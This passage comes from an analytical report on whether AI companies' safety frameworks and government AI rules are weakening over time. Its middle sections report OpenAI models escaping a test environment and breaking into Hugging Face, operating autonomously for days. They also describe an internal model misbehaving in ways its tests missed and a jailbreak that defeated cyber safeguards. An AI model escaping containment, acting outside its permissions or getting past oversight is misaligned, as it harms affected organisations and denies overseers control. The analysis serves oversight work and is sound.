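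Most revisions contain changes in both directions, so the truth lies between these extremes. The sign test on revisions has the opposite fault, because it treats a revision with 94% weakenings, like OpenAI's, the same as one with 63%. A signed-rank test, which also accounts for how lopsided each revision was, gives a probability of 0.013. But it ranks xAI's February 2025 edit as the most lopsided, because that edit's only change was a weakening. Without that edit, the probability is 0.027.

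Adding or removing one revision is enough to move the simpler test's p-value across 0.05, so that threshold should not decide whether the changes amount to a trend. The counts are fairly good evidence that revisions have tended to weaken existing commitments, but much weaker evidence than the first row suggests.

All these tests also assume that, without drift, half the changes would be weakenings. Zhu points out that no theory predicts this. Companies might write an ambitious first version and trim it after trying to follow it, in which case most changes in the early revisions of any new policy would be weakenings. The policy would still have become weaker, but the weakening might soon stop.

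Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before January 2026 (113 of 144) and 72% in later ones (117 of 162). With so few revisions so far, the difference is too small to show that the weakening has slowed, and it doesn't suggest that the weakening has sped up.

### Do new commitments cancel out lost ones?

Counting each of the 173 added commitments as a strengthening lowers the share of changes that weakened the frameworks from 75% to 48% (230 of 479).

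The pattern across revisions also disappears when additions are included. Six of the twelve revisions then lean towards weakening, five towards strengthening, and one is tied. A third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 revision. Without Meta, the share of weakenings is 55%.

xAI is the only company with several revisions for which Zhu traced every one, so its counts can be put through the cumulative sum test. In the table below, the score is the number of weakenings minus the number of strengthenings, divided by the number of commitments in the earlier version. The allowance is 0.05.

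| xAI revision | Score without additions | Running total | Score with additions | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 Feb 2025 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Feb to Aug 2025 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Aug to Dec 2025 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Dec 2025 to June 2026 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

A limit of 0.2 would trigger an alarm under the first count but not the second. Someone who chose the limit or the counting rule after seeing the results could reach either conclusion.

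Both ways of counting can mislead. Leaving out additions is unfair to a company that drops an old test and introduces a better one under a different heading. Counting every addition as a full strengthening is too generous, because a sentence about what a company "may" do can count as much as a firm promise. The number of additions also depends on writing style, since a company that spreads one procedure over six sentences may be credited with six commitments.

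Weighting the changes by importance would help, but someone has to choose the weights. A revision might delete a pause commitment and add ten minor promises, such as dating every report and naming a contact person. With equal weights, the framework's score rises by nine points. If the pause commitment counts as much as ten minor promises, the score stays the same, and if it counts as much as twenty, the score falls by ten points.

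It is more useful to check whether the new promises reduce the same danger as the old one. A company could date all its reports, name its contact person and still release a model that it would have had to hold back under the pause commitment. One addition can also outweigh many deletions. If a company gave an outside body the power to block a release, few people would mind that it had deleted ten details about report formatting.

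The subjects companies write about most have the most influence on unweighted counts. In Zhu's data, the largest of nine subject categories is governance, with 86 material changes, including Microsoft's switch from six-monthly to yearly reviews. The category that covers what a company must do after a bad test result has 60, including a change Anthropic made in 2024. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Zhu matches this promise to a passage in version 2.0 where Anthropic says it will "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it cannot put the required safeguards in place at once. The totals count this change and Microsoft's as one weakening each.

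A monitor can reduce disputes by naming a short list of core commitments in advance and reporting on them separately, so that additions elsewhere can't hide a loss among them. For all other commitments, it can state how much the weights would have to change to reverse the result. Anthropic's version 3.0 weakened 56 commitments and strengthened or added 30, so the net result is a weakening even if every addition is given full weight. Meta's 2026 revision weakened 11 and strengthened or added 70, so each weakening would have to count, on average, more than six times as much as each of the other changes to reverse the result.

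### Scorecards as a record over time

Another approach is to grade each company at regular intervals and track how its grade changes. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, tests for dangerous capabilities and how openly they share information. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

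The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024*, covered six companies. *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* covered seven, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* covered eight, and the July 2026 edition covered nine. The table shows the six companies that appear in all four editions. Z.ai was called Zhipu AI in the first two.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
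| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Average of all companies graded | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

The last two rows differ because the newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, all have low scores, which pull down the average of all companies. In July 2026 that average was almost back where it started. The six original companies are still well above their 2024 level, although they slipped in the latest edition.

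Meta is the only company whose score rose every time. The chance that four scores would do this by luck is 1 in 24, the same as for four versions of a framework. With six companies, however, the chance that at least one company's score would rise every time by luck is about 23%.

Letter grades can make small changes in score look larger. On the July 2026 scorecard, OpenAI has a downward arrow because a loss of 0.03 points moved it from C+ to C. DeepMind lost 0.07 points but has no arrow because its grade stayed the same. The text of the same report still gives OpenAI a C+. If four reviewers graded each area, two or three slightly harsher marks could account for OpenAI's loss.

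The index also shows that a broken promise can have little effect on a company's average score. In July 2026, the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Compared with December 2025, Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01, OpenAI's by 0.03 and DeepMind's by 0.07, while Meta's rose by 0.22. The December edition could already have taken OpenAI's competitor clause into account, since it dates from April 2025, but Anthropic dropped its pause commitment between the two editions.

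Anthropic's grade for its safety framework nevertheless rose from C+ to B−. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel also gave it credit for detailed definitions and for outside reviews of its risk reports. The criticism and the higher grade are compatible because the panel grades how good a framework is now. Its four indicators cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process, and none specifically measures whether the company has kept its earlier promises.

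Averaging hides other changes. Between December and July, four of Anthropic's six area grades went up and two went down, but the overall score hardly moved.

The scoring method has changed between editions. The first used 42 indicators, the third 35 and the fourth 37. The two newest indicators cover serious safety incidents and military use, so a company's score could fall because reviewers had started to look at something it was already doing. The source of the grades for safety frameworks also changed. According to the institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), the July 2025 edition included grades from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates these frameworks. In the July 2026 edition, SaferAI supplied indicators and evidence, and the panel did all the scoring.

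Companies can also raise their scores by disclosing more. Hardin reports that OpenAI overtook DeepMind in 2025 partly by publishing its whistleblowing policy and sharing information with the institute. Meta did not answer the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition but did for July 2026, and its score rose. xAI stopped answering and its score fell, although reviewers also had serious complaints about its conduct, including reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children. Openness is valuable in itself, but a score that rises because of it does not show that the company has become more careful.

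The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower purpose, which is to measure whether developers disclose particular kinds of information about their models. It has appeared in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Zhu summarises its finding as an initial improvement in transparency followed by a decline. Three editions are too few to establish a trend. Three scores in random order would fall steadily one time in six, and here transparency rose first. The index also cannot directly detect drift in a safety framework, because a company could weaken its framework steadily, publish every version, and keep full marks for disclosing it.

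### When the raters change

Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, told Axios that the index unfairly penalises companies that release their models openly, whose customers can add their own safety controls. If Mistral is right, its score is too low. But a bias that stays the same between editions lowers the score equally each time, so it cannot create a trend. A false trend appears when the raters' standards change from one edition to the next.

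Political scientists have debated this question at length in studying whether democracy is declining around the world. Most studies of that decline rely on experts who score each country. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) instead used indicators that need less judgement, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

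*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, a reply to Little and Meng's work, sets out the two explanations they considered for the gap. Would-be autocrats may have become subtler, doing damage that simple indicators miss. Or heavy media coverage of threats to democracy may have made the experts more sensitive, so that they would score the same event worse today than ten years ago. Little and Meng accept that both could be true, but argue that expert bias probably accounts for at least part of the gap. They also concede that they cannot rule out a major decline that only expert judgement can detect.

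Other researchers disagreed about how far the criticism applies. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, responded for Freedom House, an American organisation that publishes one of the best-known sets of scores. She pointed to the make-up of its analyst team to question whether an American media echo chamber could explain its results. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* is closer to the critics' view. Its scores, based on observable facts, show no change or at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy. Freedom House's scores do not follow the recent pattern in those facts.

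Choosing what to count also requires judgement. A government can hold elections on time and lose some of them while it puts pressure on judges and newspapers. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) describes a trade-off between subjective measures, which leave more room for bias, and objective ones, which may miss important aspects of erosion that are hard to measure.

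Both explanations could apply to AI. A company that expects outsiders to check its numerical thresholds could keep the numbers and weaken the clause on who decides whether a model has crossed them. Reviewers who read about repeated broken promises might start to mark ambiguous wording more harshly. They might also get used to weak frameworks and mark them more gently, in which case scores could stay steady while the frameworks got weaker.

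When Zhu recoded the disputed changes, the lenient rate fell by 23 points, even though the documents were the same. If the two figures had come from different years, the drop would have looked like a large improvement in openness.

Having current raters regrade an old document can separate changes in the raters from changes in the framework. Suppose a panel gave a framework 60 points in 2024, and the 2026 panel gives its successor 50 and the 2024 text 52. Eight of the ten lost points come from the change in raters, and two come from the change in the framework.

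As a simpler step, the Future of Life Institute could publish the average grades from the four people who have sat on all four of its panels (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur). The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it already holds them and could average them for each edition, at least in the areas that all four people graded. This would remove the effect of changes in the panel's membership, but not of changes in the four reviewers' standards.

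Regrading old texts would deal with those too, but hindsight may bias the new grades. A panel that reads Anthropic's 2023 framework today knows that the company later dropped the pause commitment, and may give the original promise less credit than it would have received at the time. Removing the company's name and the date would not help much, because most experts would recognise the text.

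## How can oversight weaken while the rule stays the same?

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that critics thought its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in this case. If the critics were right, OpenAI had dropped a protection, but comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed this because OpenAI had published no new version since April 2025.

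Oversight can weaken in practice when people interpret a rule more narrowly, apply it late or not at all, or lack the staff and money to enforce it. It can also weaken through drift in the narrow sense, when everyone follows the rule faithfully but circumstances have changed so much that the rule is no longer adequate.

### A narrower reading of OpenAI's safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). For models at that level, a table in the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", meaning large-scale use by OpenAI itself. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or hiding what it can do.

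The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping these safeguards. OpenAI had already addressed the point in its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report released with the model, where it called its own wording ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

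The framework gives each side some support. The column that lists the safeguards doesn't mention autonomy; that condition appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. OpenAI can point out that the safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and that the only misalignment risk beside this safeguard involves autonomy. But a second table already covers models that combine long-range autonomy with High capabilities in any category, and proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for them. The cybersecurity entry mostly repeats that proposal if OpenAI's reading is right, but adds a separate requirement if the critics are right.

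In April 2025, long before the dispute, the blog ailabwatch interpreted the table to mean that High cyber capability triggers the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but qualified this with "probably". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". On balance the wording favours the critics, but OpenAI's reading could still be sincere.

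The difference matters because autonomy is hard to measure. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. Its reading of the framework therefore made a safeguard depend on a condition it could not yet test well. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, which it considered more than the framework required. But it reviewed the models' actions after the fact, and said this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

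The condition became harder to rely on in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

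Some experts also argued that the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, only that it was reviewing the incident. Johnston thought a plain reading supported the experts but said the wording was open to dispute. One version of the threshold requires a model to find previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of a certain kind while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

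OpenAI has promised to state the autonomy condition more explicitly in a future version of the framework. Someone comparing versions will then see the narrower trigger for the first time, months after the company began to apply it. OpenAI could describe the edit as a clarification, and a coder would need to know about the February dispute to understand why others might call it a weakening.

### Tests that come late or not at all

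A company can also agree with its critics about what a rule means and still fail to apply it on time. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, gives a timeline for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its *Open Letter Background Information*. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety tests. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini said there was no model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, because the release was "experimental", though the public could already use the model. Google later said it had tested the model internally before release.

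A dispute over a later Google release is more complicated. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends more effort on a problem. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which applied at the time, committed Google to a further risk assessment whenever a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

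Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports the update's results in subjects such as mathematics, coding and physics, but no tests for severe risks. When the Midas Project asked about such tests, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. Those evaluations appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In a follow-up, Google said that further safety evaluations had shown it could safely release the model.

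Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that the public had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous one.

Google's documents weaken the accusation but do not settle it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode and found that the model had not reached any of the framework's danger thresholds. The card also states that Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, so the spokesperson's description may have been incomplete rather than false. The framework lets Google skip steps if an earlier assessment "is still appropriate", and does not commit Google to publishing every assessment.

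But if Gallagher is right about which model was running, the old evaluations were a poor substitute for new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode scored 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google kept its promise only if it completed the new assessment before 12 February, and the card gives only the month.

xAI's case involves a number, so it leaves less to interpretation. A week after setting itself a limit of 50% on the MASK test of dishonesty, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model that scored 71.9%.

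On the evidence in Gallagher's account, xAI did not apply its own limit. xAI's defence that the limit didn't apply to a coding model has some merit, since people seldom ask a coding tool the kinds of question on which a chatbot might mislead them. But according to Gallagher, the limit covers any model and has no exemption for coding, which xAI could have included when it wrote the limit only a week earlier. Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding tools increasingly do.

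xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the figure is "just below the threshold", as Gallagher puts it, only if it measures dishonesty. Either way, a model so close to the limit gives little comfort about the margin of safety.

### Too few people to apply the rule

An organisation can keep a rule and intend to enforce it, but fail to do so for lack of staff or computing power. Content moderation on social media offers an early example. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) mentions, in its review of earlier research, Facebook posts that contributed to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Investigators attributed the failure to remove such posts partly to a lack of hiring and resources for languages with fewer users.

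AI companies rely more on automated monitors, but these also create work for people. OpenAI built a monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex to detect dangerous cyber activity. On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, only 24.1% of the responses it flagged belonged in the dangerous categories, so a reviewer would have to read about four flagged responses to find one that did. The proportion could be higher or lower in ordinary use.

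OpenAI accepted many false alarms so that the monitor would miss fewer real attacks. It also warned that false alarms add to automated and human review and create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem, which can delay finding malicious users. If the number of flags grows faster than the number of reviewers, each flag gets less attention even though the monitor works as before.

Monitoring also uses computing power that a company could use for research or sell to customers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the breach adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company under pressure to reduce that overhead could check a sample of its models' work instead of all of it. If its framework said only that it "monitors internal use", that statement would still be true after the change.

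### When the world outgrows the rule

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to screen applications, and the law requires a caseworker to check every refusal. If the system refuses 30 applications a day, one caseworker working eight hours has 16 minutes for each. The agency then extends the system to more applicants, and refusals rise to 300 a day.

| Refusals per day | Minutes for each | Refusals that could get a 12-minute check |
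|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | All 30 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 40 |

The legal duty is the same in both rows, and the agency can report each year that a person checked every refusal. To give each case 16 minutes again, it would need ten caseworkers. An agency that already had ten and dismissed nine would have the same reduced time for each case, so anyone monitoring the rule should track minutes per case rather than just staff or caseload.

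The share of refusals that the caseworker overturns is also informative, but ambiguous. If it falls from 10% to 1% as the caseload grows, the checks may have become superficial, or the system may have improved. A second person could find out which by rechecking a random sample of the refusals without time pressure.

AI developers face a similar problem when they release models more often. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that frequent releases required tests that it could scale up, along with periodic "deeper dives" to confirm that the quicker tests still worked. Automation may be a sensible way to handle the larger volume, but the deeper tests that check whether it works take more time and are therefore easier to postpone.

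Fixed legal thresholds, such as the 10^26 computing operations in California's SB 53, can weaken as methods for building AI improve. If a dangerous capability took 4 × 10^26 operations to produce today and better methods halved that requirement every year, it would take 10^26 after two years. A developer could then build the same capability without exceeding the threshold.

The halving rate is an invented figure for a real trend. OpenAI said in the same framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". A model that reasons for longer about each problem uses more computing power after training, which a threshold for training does not count.

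The law could still cover more models each year, because developers keep spending more on training. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of policies, puts the growth in computing power used to train the most advanced models at roughly tenfold a year. It also describes rules for fast-moving AI as often "obsolete on arrival", but cites this as background and does not test it. The number of covered models could rise even as more dangerous models fall below the threshold. It would be more useful to check what the most capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can do, and whether that has changed since the law passed.

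Some fixed reference points make a rule more durable. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons measures how much a model helps a person compared with the tools available in 2021. If the comparison were with today's tools, each new generation of AI would raise the baseline, and a model could provide a lot of dangerous help without seeming to add much. But applying this threshold requires testing what the model can do, which is harder than counting the operations used to train it.

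### Repeating the same test

Outsiders can detect some changes in practice by repeatedly asking a model the same questions. Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman that does this to track when models refuse to produce a text. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's research themes and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched these topics to Wikipedia pages to get 3,121 texts, which they also translated into Chinese.

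AI Watchman runs automatically biweekly. It prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model to repeat the Wikipedia texts, and records when they refuse. It also sends the texts to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags objectionable content. Wikipedia's neutral tone makes a model less likely to refuse a text because of its style rather than its subject. Because the texts stay the same, a change in refusals suggests a change in the system, though it could also be chance.

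The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the material. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would, which suggests that the method can detect a real change. It also picked up two changes that OpenAI had not announced:

- In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more content about Israel.
- In early September 2025, GPT-5 started to refuse content about medication abortion. Around the same time, legislators in Texas passed a bill that allows lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills by mail.

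Dai and colleagues present these as leads for further investigation. The timing does not show that OpenAI responded to the war in Gaza or the Texas bill, or even that anyone at the company decided on a new policy. Refusals were also rare, at about 37 to 122 of the 3,121 texts (1.2% to 3.9%). With so few refusals spread across 52 categories, the rates in a few categories will jump by chance. A change that persists over several rounds is better evidence than one that appears once.

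Both of these changes made a model more restrictive, but researchers could use the same design to look for weaker safeguards. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours looking for a way around OpenAI's cyber safeguards. It found a jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests when it could make up to 200 attempts at each. If the institute repeated the exercise on later models with the same requests and effort, it could tell whether the safeguards had become easier to defeat.

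### Comparing promises with publications

When only the company can run a test, outsiders can list what it promised to do and check what it published with each release. For example, Google reviewed the severe risks of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 because of its "exceptional differences" from previous models, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. Google reported the review in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

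| Google release | Date | Severe-risk results published with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | March 2025 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | A dedicated review |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | A separate report |
| Updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A week later | A full evaluation |

These five releases are only part of Google's output, and they show no steady decline. Both gaps occurred when Google described a release as less than a new model, first as an experiment and then as a mode of an existing model. A monitor who checked only the releases that Google called new models would have found no gaps. Monitors should therefore list every release the public can use, whatever the company calls it.

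Compliance trackers such as the Midas Project's Watchtower collect alleged breaches of this kind. They are a good place to start, but the Midas Project is also a party to these disputes. It accused OpenAI of breaking California's law and questioned Google about Deep Think. Its entries are therefore worth checking against the companies' own documents, which in these two cases were more favorable to Google than to OpenAI.

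No one is responsible for settling such disagreements before a model is released. California can fine companies that break their own frameworks, but when Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

### Practice inside the company

All these methods depend on something outsiders can use or read. AI Watchman could not have tested the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack, and until OpenAI disclosed that the model existed, nobody outside the company could have compared its published evaluations with the promised ones.

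The rule in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerns internal deployment, so most of the evidence is not public. OpenAI said its monitoring suggested the model was unlikely to act against its developers' intentions, but outsiders would need the monitoring records to check this. Even the system card's section on cyber safeguards only summarizes an internal report. OpenAI left out details that could help attackers. That risk is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but not necessarily from an inspector.

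Another case is known only because OpenAI described it. During limited, monitored use of an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what staff had seen, strengthened the safeguards, and then restored access. This is how a monitoring rule should work, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the case. But it also shows that a model can pass a company's tests and still misbehave in use, and outsiders cannot count the cases that companies do not disclose.

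OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists close monitoring of models' behaviour among the company's measures for internal deployment. A company could reduce how much internal use its monitors cover, how many alerts people read, or how long they spend on each, without changing the wording of its policy or the behaviour of its public models. An outside check would need to establish all three.

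## Are governments' AI rules getting weaker?

On 2 December 2026, two new bans took effect under the EU AI Act. The Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start four months earlier, but the EU had postponed them to December 2027. European rules could therefore look like they were getting stricter or weaker, depending on which of these changes someone followed.

A fair answer requires a record of the changes that strengthened rules as well as those that weakened them. Each entry gives the old rule, the new rule and whether the change affected the rule's scope, timing, obligations or enforcement. Bills need to be recorded separately, because a legislature that softens a bill before passing it has not weakened any rule in force.

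### What the EU changed

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Under the original *Article 113, EU AI Act*, the bans on the most harmful practices applied from February 2025, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most other duties were due on 2 August 2026, including those for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, were due a year later.

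The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to take effect. The table shows its main changes. The last row shows a power that began on the date set in 2024.

| Subject | Old rule | New rule | What moved | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 | Timing | Looser |
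| High-risk AI in products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 | Timing | Looser |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | All systems from 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market from 2 December 2026 | Timing | Looser |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support its development | Obligation | Looser |
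| AI "safety components" that can make a product high-risk | Broad definition | Excludes parts used only for convenience, efficiency and similar purposes, unless their failure is dangerous | Scope | Looser |
| Fines for companies just above the small-business limit | A fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is higher | Whichever is lower | Enforcement | Looser |
| AI in machinery | High-risk duties in the AI Act | Matching duties due in machinery law by August 2028 | Scope | Unclear |
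| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Scope | Stricter |
| AI systems built on a company's own model | The EU's AI Office supervises some of them | Wider remit, with detailed powers to inspect and fine | Enforcement | Stricter |
| General-purpose models | No power to fine developers | Power to fine from 2 August 2026 | Enforcement | Stricter |

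The duty on staff knowledge, which the Act calls AI literacy, is the clearest case of a loosened rule that companies already had to follow. The loosening is modest. The old text already required companies to ensure sufficient literacy only "to their best extent", and the new text adds that they need not guarantee any individual a specific level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, is slightly off both when it says the amendments rolled back nothing in force and when it lists this duty as softened from one of result to one of effort.

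The narrower definition of a safety component may reduce protection only slightly if the old one covered harmless parts, as the legislators argued. But whether a part has a safety function depends largely on how its provider describes its purpose. If authorities rarely check these descriptions, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by describing a part as a convenience.

The new bans cover apps made to undress people in photographs. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), they also apply to a general image tool if it foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

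The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, gained responsibility for AI systems made by the same corporate group as their underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order companies to give it access to their systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The legislators wrote that the Commission should give the Office enough permanent expert staff, but they put this in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty of its own. They left the funding to the budget process.

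These powers are separate from the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, which the EU did not postpone. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the power to fine these developers has applied since August 2026. This power matters most for the advanced models that safety frameworks cover.

### The case for the delay, and against it

The European Union's legislators gave two main reasons in the recitals for postponing the high-risk dates. The technical standards that show companies how to meet the duties were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce them. Without these, companies would have had to guess how to comply, and pay again if they guessed wrong. The delay was also part of a wider plan to cut red tape. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission wants to reduce administrative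 burdens by at least 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2029. The Commission gave a general assurance that the changes would not reduce protection, but set no comparable target for it.

The Commission's first version, published in November 2025, was more flexible. It would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with a delay of at most 16 months, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025). If the support was ready early, the Commission could have started the compliance period itself. High-risk uses would then have had six months to comply and products a year, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*.

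Parliament and the member state governments chose fixed dates instead. For high-risk uses, they chose the latest date the proposal allowed, so the duties can no longer start early if the standards arrive on time. But late standards no longer postpone that date automatically.

The EU's data protection authorities objected before the law passed. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB, which represents the national authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, expressed concern about postponing core provisions while AI was changing so quickly (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, they accepted the practical difficulties but warned that a delay could affect fundamental rights.

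They had more success on two other points. They wanted companies to keep a duty on AI literacy, and the final law retains a weaker one. They also wanted companies to keep registering systems that they had judged "not high-risk", according to the National Law Review. The final law keeps the register but shortens the entries, which no longer have to summarise why a company considers its system exempt. Companies must still document their reasoning and show it to authorities on request, but the public loses an easy way to spot dubious exemptions.

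Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. Her criticism supports one part of the legislators' case, because most of the high-risk duties are still in the law.

But a 16-month delay can have effects that last much longer, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, until someone significantly changes their design. Suppose a company first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027. The tool would have had to meet the high-risk duties from its first sale under the old timetable. Under the new one, the company can keep selling the unchanged tool to private employers after December 2027 without meeting them. Providers and users of systems intended for public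 authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the systems haven't changed.

The exemption covers a type and model, not just the copies already sold, so a single early sale can be enough to exempt later copies. Frequent software changes may limit the harm, but a company would have a reason to avoid improvements that count as a significant change.

### The federal government withdraws

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation weakened the rules, but it was not governance drift because it removed an obligation outright and in public.

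The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute to test models and write guidance. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its job now also includes assessing foreign AI systems and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Neither version could force companies to submit models, so the change altered the institute's purpose more than companies' duties.

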